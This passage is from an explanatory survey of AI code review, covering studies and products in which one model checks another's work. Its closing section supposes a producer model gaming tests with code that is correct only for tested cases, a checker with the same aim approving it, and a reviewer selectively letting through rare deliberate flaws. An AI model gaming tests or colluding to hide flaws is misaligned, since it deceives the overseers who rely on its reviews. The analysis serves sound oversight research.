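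Song had earlier reported a significant advantage for fresh sessions, based on the first run alone. In that run, fresh sessions scored 37.2% and same-session reviews 25.7%. In the second run, fresh sessions scored lower than same-session reviews, at 25.0% and 28.6%. The two kinds of review found largely the same errors, overlapping at least as much as two fresh sessions did with each other.

This doesn't show that fresh sessions are useless, because the comparison mixes two changes. The reviewer in the original conversation could also see the request, while the one in the fresh session saw only the finished work. A fresh session that included the request scored 23.8%, which wasn't significantly different from 28.6% either. Perhaps a direct instruction to find errors already overcomes most of a model's bias toward its own work. Fresh sessions are easy to set up and may still help in long conversations,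 but these results don't justify relying on them as the main safeguard.

Asking Claude to review again in the same conversation made its reviews worse. After a first review, the user thanked Claude, said it might have missed something and asked it to look again. F1 was 21.7%, significantly lower than for a single fresh review. This result fits Anthropic's warning about reviewers told to find gaps.

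Withholding the original request from outside models had little clear effect. It left GPT-5.4's score almost unchanged and raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's by about two points and Gemini 2.5 Flash's by three. Song did not test these changes for significance, and Flash's gain shrinks to about one point if failed sessions count as zero. A checker without the request might judge the work with fewer assumptions, but it can't detect that the work misses a requirement, such as excluding refunded orders in the shop example.

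All of these figures depend on records with serious problems, most of which Song discloses. Song excluded one run because 92% of its error descriptions appeared word for word in the script that wrote the files, so the descriptions may not have been a model's unedited output. The remaining records of Claude's reviews contain no raw output to check against. Song also excluded 14 sessions in which a call to an outside model failed.

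The scoring could have favoured either side. A program matched the reports to the planted errors partly by Korean keywords, but 20 of Claude's 30 fresh reviews in the main run were in English, so it may have missed some of Claude's catches. Even so, Claude caught 56 errors in that run, compared with 37 and 29 in the other two runs. GPT-5.4 worked as an agent that could read files in its working directory. Song has no record of which directory it used, so GPT-5.4 might have had access to the answer file, though none of its reports mentions it. For every model, a report of a real error that nobody had planted counted as a false alarm.

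### A result that a correction removed

Differences between runs also undid a result by Kwon (2026), in *We Fixed the Scorer First, and Cluster Correction Killed Our Own Planted-Defect*. Kwon planted defects in eight program files and had two models, Codex and Gemini, review each file three times. In the single-pass version of the system, each model listed the problems once. In the double-pass version, each model then looked again and revised its list. The single pass found the planted defect in 14 of 24 reviews and the double pass in 22. A standard test that treated these as 24 independent reviews gave p = 0.017, which would usually count as significant.

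But three reviews of one file are not independent. In 21 of the 32 combinations of file and system, either all three reviews found the defect or none did. Kwon therefore compared the systems file by file. The double pass did better on five files and tied on the other three. If neither system were really better, each of the five would be as likely to favour one as the other, and the probability that all five would favour the same one is:

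2 × (1/2)⁵ = 0.0625

That p-value is above the usual threshold of 0.05. In a second comparison, Kwon's system found 18 defects and an outside tool found 9, and the p-value rose from 0.019 to 0.109. Kwon withdrew both claims of a significant difference. Kwon also withdrew the idea that models benefit from seeing each other's lists, because reviews with the other model's list found 18 defects and reviews without it found 22.

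Two versions of the system gave the models the same first prompt, yet they found 15 and 20 defects in the first pass. The second pass added only three and two, respectively, all in one file. It kept every defect the first pass had found, but may have added false alarms. Kwon calculates that a reliable answer would need roughly 12 to 25 files for most plausible effects, and that more runs on the same eight files wouldn't help.

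Xiang and colleagues avoided this mistake by using 116 different problems, with one result for each pairing. But they ran the experiment only once, so some of the 13 regressions might not happen again.

### Errors that have already passed the tests

Song and Kwon both used planted errors. At work, a checker faces natural ones, often in code that has already passed the producer's tests.

Dong (2026), in *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit*, collected natural errors by having Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, write two solutions to each of 540 short Python problems. Of these solutions, 110 passed the visible tests, which the model was given, but failed a larger hidden set. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra was then given the instructions and the visible tests, and reviewed these 110 solutions along with 150 that had passed every test.

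One reading caught 10.7% of the wrong programs. Eight independent readings together caught 30.0%, but they also raised false alarms on 16.0% of the correct programs. Twenty readings by three models from two companies caught 48.2% of the wrong programs and raised false alarms on 36.0% of the correct ones.

Many of the missed programs may not have been clearly wrong. Two models judged that the instructions didn't settle the disputed behaviour in 44 of 57 programs that all three models had missed. The shop's request is similarly unclear about partly refunded orders. But no person confirmed these judgments, and one of the two models was the Claude agent that had designed and run the studies under Dong's direction.

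The same problem arises in larger programs. In *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026) had three Claude 5.5 models review 90 changes that AI agents had written to fix reported problems in Django, a widely used web framework. All 90 had passed the benchmark's original tests. By stricter tests and a later check of the labels, 55 were wrong and 35 were correct. Unlike the checkers in the contest experiment, these models could read the whole project and write and run tests. They could accept or reject a change but not rewrite it. Two of the three researchers work for a company whose product uses this kind of review.

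| Checker | Wrong changes accepted, low effort | Medium effort | High effort | Correct changes rejected, high effort | Cost per review, high effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus | 67% | 47% | 45% | 2 of 35 | $0.12 |
| Sonnet | 65% | 60% | 49% | 3 of 35 | $0.05 |
| Haiku | 78% | 64% | 51% | 4 of 35 | $0.01 |

More effort helped, but every checker still accepted at least 45% of the wrong changes. Roughly one in six of agents' Django changes that pass the original tests is wrong. At that rate, 83% of changes would be correct before review, and about 91% of those Opus accepted at high effort would be correct.

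In 111 of the 290 reviews that accepted a wrong change, the checker described the behaviour that made it wrong but apparently decided that the defect didn't matter enough to reject the change. That decision could be a mistake or a reasonable reading of the request. A model that classified the 55 wrong changes judged that the original problem report didn't require the tested behaviour for 32 of them and clearly required it for only six. Opus accepted one of those six at medium and high effort, but six cases are too few for a reliable rate.

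Knowing the right answer didn't seem to help either. Shen and colleagues gave Opus only the problem reports and asked it to write the official fixes. It reproduced two-thirds of the new lines, so it had probably seen many of the fixes in training. At high effort, it accepted 57% of the wrong changes when it could reproduce the whole official fix and 31% when it could reproduce only part of it. Perhaps a change that resembles a remembered fix looks correct at a glance, but this explanation is tentative because the two groups of problems may also differ in difficulty.

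False alarm rates are also uncertain, because work labeled correct can contain real errors. Model coders judged that 18 of the 27 rejections of correct changes described a real defect that the official fix also has. In another of Dong's experiments, GPT-5.6 Terra objected to 12 of 74 scientific results that were supposed to be clean. Eight of the objections turned out to be right, because the researchers had made mistakes in preparing the material.

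Whether planted errors are easier to catch than natural ones depends on how the errors were selected. McAleese and colleagues found their planted bugs harder for people to spot than their natural ones, because a person had already noticed each natural bug. Dong's natural errors had survived a round of tests, which removes the obvious mistakes. Planted errors are good for comparing two checkers because everyone can agree on what counts as a catch, but they can't be used to measure the escape rate, which depends on the producer's own errors.

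### A stronger checker or a different one

Paying for another company's model to review the work makes sense if that model catches different errors. The review may also help just because the other model is better, and the two explanations are easy to confuse.

In the contest experiment, the models' ability seems to account for the whole result. If using a different model as the checker helped in itself, the two cross-model pairings should have solved more problems in total than the two same-model pairings. They solved 200 (104 and 96), while the same-model pairings solved 204 (98 and 106). Song's results also suggest this, though less firmly, since two reviews by GPT-5.4 did almost as well as one by each model. Gemini 2.5 Flash, the weakest outside checker, scored no higher than Claude did in a fresh session.

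Lu and colleagues make the best case for choosing a checker that differs from the producer. They had 21 models check their own and each other's answers on nine benchmarks. They measured the gain from checking as the share of approved answers that are right minus the share of all answers that are right. In the earlier example of 100 functions, the gain is 84% − 70%, or 14 points. The gain was smallest when models checked their own answers and largest when they checked answers from a different model family. Stronger models were also more likely to approve wrong answers from themselves or their own family.

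Part of this pattern may arise because a strong model's own answers contain few errors to correct, whereas the answers it checks from other families include those of much weaker models. But that wouldn't explain why strong models wrongly approved more of their own family's errors, so some of the benefit of using a different model is probably real. Most of the tasks were mathematics, logic and general knowledge, not code review.

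Comparisons between checkers from different companies can also mislead if one checker is stricter. Dong replaced GPT-5.6 Terra with Claude Sonnet 4.6, a stronger model than the producer but from the same company. When only objections serious enough to block the program were counted, Sonnet caught 4 of the 110 wrong programs (3.6%) in eight readings, while Terra caught 33 (30%). When every objection was counted, Sonnet caught 59.1% and Terra 34.5%, but Sonnet also raised more false alarms. Sonnet's settings made its eight readings nearly identical, so repeating them added little.

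The checker's instructions also made a large difference. When Dong added one sentence telling the checker to look for what the visible tests didn't cover, the checker flagged 25 of 56 wrong programs instead of 10. But after the producer revised the programs, the share that passed the hidden tests rose by only 5.4 percentage points, which could be chance.

The evidence for choosing a checker by ability is currently stronger than the evidence for choosing one from a different company than the producer. Between two checkers of similar ability and strictness, the one from the other company is the safer choice. None of these studies ran a proper test, which would take two equally good models, have each review both models' drafts, and adjust their instructions until they raised false alarms equally often.

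An ordinary program can differ from a model more than another model does. Dong planted faults in 140 tables of scientific data, such as mixed units and duplicated rows. A conventional program, written from the tables' documentation, flagged 92 of them, and GPT-5.6 Terra flagged 65. Together they flagged 112, close to the 114 expected if their catches were independent. The program missed values that broke no written rule, such as an average atomic radius far too small for the atoms involved, while the model missed every duplicated row.

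On reported results, a program that compared each number with its source caught all 49 reports that contradicted their own records, but none of the 25 in which someone had written the same false number everywhere. The model flagged 23 of those 25, usually by working out the answer from the code.

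## Evidence from review systems in daily use

In most of those experiments, someone knew which programs were wrong. Companies that use checkers on everyday work rarely know that, so their published figures mostly describe what developers did with the checkers' comments. Developers act on many of these comments, but the number of errors the checkers miss is much harder to find out.

### Automatic review of proposed changes

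At OpenAI, a model reviews every pull request, whether the code comes from a person or from Codex, the company's programming agent. The checker uses the same underlying model as Codex, and it can read the whole project and run code. When Trębacz and colleagues gave GPT-5 these abilities instead of showing it only the changed lines, it caught more critical problems and raised fewer false alarms. By October 2025, the system was also handling more than 100,000 pull requests a day from outside the company.

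The checker comments on 36% of the pull requests that Codex wrote entirely by itself. Authors change the code in response to 46% of those comments, compared with 53% of its comments on people's pull requests. Trębacz and colleagues take this as a sign that the model checks its own code about as effectively as other code. But the 46% and 53% cover only comments the checker made, so if it missed some kind of error in its own code, the 46% wouldn't change.

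They also tested the checker on known issues. It found a larger share of them in human-written code than in Codex's, and its results on Codex's code fell faster as its thinking budget shrank. Shared blind spots would produce this pattern, but so would harder bugs in Codex's code, since Codex may already have removed the easy ones. The test could also understate the problem. The known issues were comments by an earlier review model that people had confirmed, so an error that both models miss couldn't be among them.

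In Anthropic's Code Review product, several checker agents examine a change in the context of the whole project, each looking for a different kind of problem. A further step removes false alarms by comparing their findings with how the code behaves. Customers can have a review start when a pull request opens, after every update, or only on request. The checkers never approve or block a change, according to the product's manual, *Code Review*.

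An average review takes about 20 minutes and costs $15 to $25. That is more than a hundred times the $0.12 that Shen and colleagues paid per high-effort Opus review of Django changes, though a team of agents does more work and the pull requests may be larger.

Anthropic runs its code review system on nearly all its own code. *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* reports that the share of pull requests getting substantive comments has risen from 16% to 54%. The checkers find something in 84% of changes longer than 1,000 lines, with an average of 7.5 issues, and in 31% of changes shorter than 50 lines. They flagged a one-line change that looked routine but would have broken the login system of a live service. The engineer said afterwards that they wouldn't have caught it.

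Engineers mark fewer than 1% of the findings as incorrect. This is encouraging, but the figure leaves out wrong comments that engineers ignore without marking. The rise from 16% to 54% is in the share of pull requests with comments, not the number of defects.

### A second opinion during the work

GitHub's Copilot can get criticism from a second model before it writes any code. GitHub's *About the rubber duck agent* describes this critic, which comes from a different model family than the model doing the work. The agent is named after programmers' habit of explaining a problem to a rubber duck. At first, Claude models did the work and GPT-5.4 criticized it. In May 2026, GitHub added a Claude critic for GPT models (GitHub, 2026).

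Copilot usually consults the critic after drafting a plan, after finishing a complex piece of code, after writing tests but before running them, or when it gets stuck. The critic can read the project but not edit it, and Copilot decides what to do with the advice. GitHub expects the greatest benefit at the planning stage, before more code depends on a bad decision. Vanhanen and Korpi similarly suggest that pairs prevent errors instead of catching them. In one case, the critic found that a proposed job scheduler would exit immediately after starting, without running any jobs.

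On SWE-Bench Pro, a benchmark of difficult problems from real projects, the critic closed 74.7% of the gap between Claude Sonnet 4.6 and the stronger Claude Opus 4.6, though the gain in score was modest. On problems that involve at least three files and normally take 70 or more steps, where the critic tended to help more, it raised Sonnet's score by 3.8%. GitHub attributes the gain to the different perspective of a model from another family. But its comparison doesn't include Sonnet with a Claude critic or GPT-5.4 working alone, so the gain could also come from the critic's greater ability or the extra computing.

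Anthropic's advisor tool pairs a cheaper Anthropic model, the producer, which does the task, with a stronger one, the advisor, which gives guidance. The producer typically calls the advisor before choosing an approach, when an error keeps coming back, or before declaring the work finished. The advisor has no tools, so it can't open a file or run a test, but it receives the whole conversation, including the results of every test the producer has run. For reviews, Anthropic instead recommends a fresh session, which doesn't include this history. The advisor can see from the conversation what the producer has tried and why, but it also reads the producer's case for its plan before evaluating it.

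AI Beat (2026) reports that Sonnet 4.6 solved 74.8% of the problems on one programming benchmark with Opus as its advisor and 72.1% without. The cost per task was 11.9% lower with the advisor. Good advice may have saved the agent some steps, as it did in one of Gandhi and colleagues' experiments.

A human navigator can speak up without being asked, but a producer model that decides when to ask for advice may not ask when it most needs to, because it has little reason to doubt a bad plan it is confident in. Anthropic's *Advisor tool*, a guide for developers, reports that in tests a short reminder to consult the advisor raised the pass rate of Haiku models by about seven percentage points, had no measurable effect on Sonnet and slightly lowered Opus's pass rate. On tasks where the producer would normally first ask at its seventh turn or later, a reminder before the second turn was associated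 with a drop of three to four points, probably because the producer hadn't yet learned enough about the problem for the advisor to say anything useful.

Anthropic and GitHub disagree about whether a model can usefully check itself. Anthropic's *Escalate hard decisions with the advisor tool* suggests using a second Opus to advise the first when "an independent check matters more than cost." GitHub argues that a model reviewing its own work has the same training and therefore the same blind spots. Each company's advice suits the product it sells, and the controlled experiments don't fully support either position.

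### Who reviews whom in public projects

Outside researchers can study AI review because many projects on GitHub are public. Selvanayagam and Ghaleb (2026), in *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests*, identified 2.83 million pull requests written by AI agents in records from January 2024 to April 2026. They found that AI had reviewed 248,641 of them, or 8.8%. The product that wrote the code also reviewed it in 208,145 of these pull requests, and a different product reviewed it in 45,269. Both counts include the 4,773 pull requests that received both kinds of review.

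Most of these developers may simply have used the reviewer that came with the product. Copilot supplied about 96% of the AI reviews of its own pull requests, whereas almost all the AI reviews of Claude Code's pull requests came from other products. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026) found, across 300 projects, that the agent was reviewing its own code in 94% of the 928 conversations in which an agent reviewed agent-written code.

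Three of the four products that Selvanayagam and Ghaleb could compare left 58% to 65% more comments per pull request on their own code than on other products' code. This is at most weak evidence against favouritism, because a small number of pull requests with many comments produced most of the difference, and the two groups of changes differed in size, language and project. A product also doesn't always use the same model, since Copilot can run on either Claude or GPT.

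People are often absent from these reviews. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) reports that, in the projects it examines, 57.6% of the agent-written pull requests with a review had only AI reviewers, and 8.1% had only human ones. A person may still have read the code in the AI-only group and merged it without commenting.

### What counts as an accepted comment

Acceptance rates vary partly because researchers count different things. Cynthia, Widyasari and colleagues (2026), in *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk*, counted a comment as resolved if someone on the project had closed the discussion attached to it. Lin, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Agentic Code Review Helpful?*, classified developers' replies to CodeRabbit. Zhong and colleagues asked whether a reviewer's suggested code ended up in the merged program. *From Code Review Comments to Reuse in Production* (2026)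 cites an estimate of how many comments developers resolve from Google's AutoCommenter, which checks code against the company's written best practices.

| Checker | What counts as success | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Copilot | Someone closes the discussion | 72.9% |
| OpenAI's Codex | The author changes the code in response | 52.7% |
| AutoCommenter | Developers resolve the comment (estimate) | About 40% |
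| CodeRabbit | A developer's reply accepts the comment | 36.4% of comments with a reply |
| 16 AI reviewers | The suggested code is in the merged program | 16.6% |

The table can't be used to rank the products, because a developer may close a discussion just to tidy the page, or fix the problem and leave the discussion open. Cynthia and colleagues read 470 unresolved discussions and found that developers had accepted the advice in 114.

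Lin and colleagues could classify only the 9% of CodeRabbit's comments that got a reply. Developers rejected 56.3% of these. The rejection rate among all comments could be lower, because developers who agree with a comment may fix the code without replying, while those who disagree have a reason to reply. Even so, a lot of checking was wasted, since developers rejected 35.8% of the comments about functional defects as invalid.

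In Zhong and colleagues' data, developers adopted 56.5% of suggestions from human reviewers, a much higher rate than for AI suggestions. But the AI reviewers made over three times as many suggestions, so developers adopted almost the same number from each, about 14,600 from AI and 14,500 from people. The researchers also examined 383 AI suggestions that developers had answered but not adopted. Of these, 28.7% were wrong. In another 24.0%, the developer fixed the problem in a different way, so the suggestion counted as not adopted even though it had led to a fix.

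How the checker presents a comment also affects whether it leads to a change. Sun, Kuang and colleagues (2025), in *Does AI Code Review Lead to Code Changes?*, studied more than 22,000 comments from 16 tools. Developers more often changed their code after comments that were short, included code, or came from a review they had requested.

None of these measures counts defects caught. A developer can accept a comment about the name of a variable, or a mistaken comment that makes the program worse. Even when the comment is right and the developer changes the code, the defect may remain. Alenezi (2026), in *AI Code Review Requires Revision-Aware Evidence of Concern Resolution*, gives the example of a function that should reject any quantity that isn't positive but accepts −3:

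1. A developer reformats the line, and the comment becomes outdated although nothing has been fixed.
2. The next version rejects negative numbers but still accepts zero.
3. A third version rejects both.
4. A later change to another part of the program makes the function accept zero again.

Alenezi built small programs with histories like this one, containing 441 such problems. A rule that treated a comment as settled once its lines had changed marked the problem as solved in nearly three-quarters of the versions that still contained it. A rule that stopped checking after the first success detected none of the problems that came back. Alenezi's alternative turns each comment into a few tests and reruns them after any change to the code they depend on. With tests written from the comments alone, it detected 88.3% of the problems that came back. These rates apply to histories designed to contain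 such cases, and nobody knows how common the cases are in real projects.

### Why missed defects rarely appear

Suppose a month's changes contain 50 defects. One checker makes 80 comments, 40 of them correct, and the developers fix those 40 defects. Another makes 20 comments, 10 of them correct, and the developers fix those 10. Both checkers have an acceptance rate of 50%, but the first misses 10 defects and the second misses 40.

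A company learns of a missed defect only if the program fails or a person notices the mistake. Someone then has to trace the defect to the change that introduced it, perhaps months earlier, and look up the checker's review of that change. Trębacz and colleagues come closest to measuring missed defects. They report seeing fewer merged changes that later needed bug fixes, but they give no figure, and better code from the producer could have had the same effect.

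User feedback has the same gap. Anthropic adds thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons to each comment and uses the responses to tune its reviewer. Developers can rate only the comments that the reviewer made, so tuning on their responses would reduce false alarms more readily than missed defects.

Selvanayagam and Ghaleb explain that public records can't show whether a producer and checker miss the same errors, because the records don't list the true defects and usually don't identify the models. They propose planting known defects in realistic pull requests and comparing reviewers that use the same model, a related model or an independent one. A company could also have people carefully review a random sample of the changes on which its checker made no comment. If they found defects in 10 out of 200, about 5% of the changes that passed without comment would contain a defect that people can find.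 Comparing this rate for code from different producers would show where the checker tends to miss defects.

### The assumption of good faith

A human navigator has reasons to want the code to be right, since the partners share responsibility for it, colleagues may remember who let a serious mistake through, and the navigator may have to help fix it. A checker model has no reputation to protect. How thoroughly it checks and what it counts as an error depend on its training and instructions. If it is built from the producer's model, it may share any flaws in that model's goals as well as gaps in its knowledge.

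Suppose training has rewarded a model for passing tests, whether or not the program does what the customer wants. As the producer, it might write a version of the shop's function that returns the right average for the three customers in the tests and zero for everyone else. A checker with the same aim could understand exactly what the function does and still approve it because the tests pass. The two runs wouldn't need to communicate or plan anything, although two agents with access to the same files might be able to. More evidence wouldn't help if the checker would approve the function anyway, but a test on a fourth customer would expose the trick regardless of either model's aim.

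Trębacz and colleagues acknowledge that they have no clean, direct way to measure whether their model is learning to get around its own checks. Their comparison of Codex's code with people's code might reveal that the checker had become generally lenient towards Codex, but not that it was selectively failing to report rare flaws. If the checker let through one deliberate flaw in every 10,000 pull requests, the percentages would look the same.

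OpenAI trains the reviewer separately from the automated checks that reward its models for writing good code, partly because training a producer too heavily on those checks may give it habits that make later review worse. But the producer and the reviewer are still the same underlying model. A critic from another company, like Copilot's, has a different training history, so it may be less likely to share a particular flaw in the producer's goals. GitHub's benchmark measures how many problems the pair solves, so it doesn't test this.

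People can also supervise a pair better if they can read the messages between the two models. Copilot shows users its own summary of the critic's comments instead of the full text, so they rely on the producer's account of the criticism. With some advisor models, including Claude Opus 5, Anthropic's API encrypts the advice, so the developer can't read what the producer receives.

Anthropic's Code Review leaves the decision to approve a change to a person, who has a reputation at stake. This protects against a checker model with the wrong aims only if the person examines the code, and a model's approval may make people less inclined to examine it.
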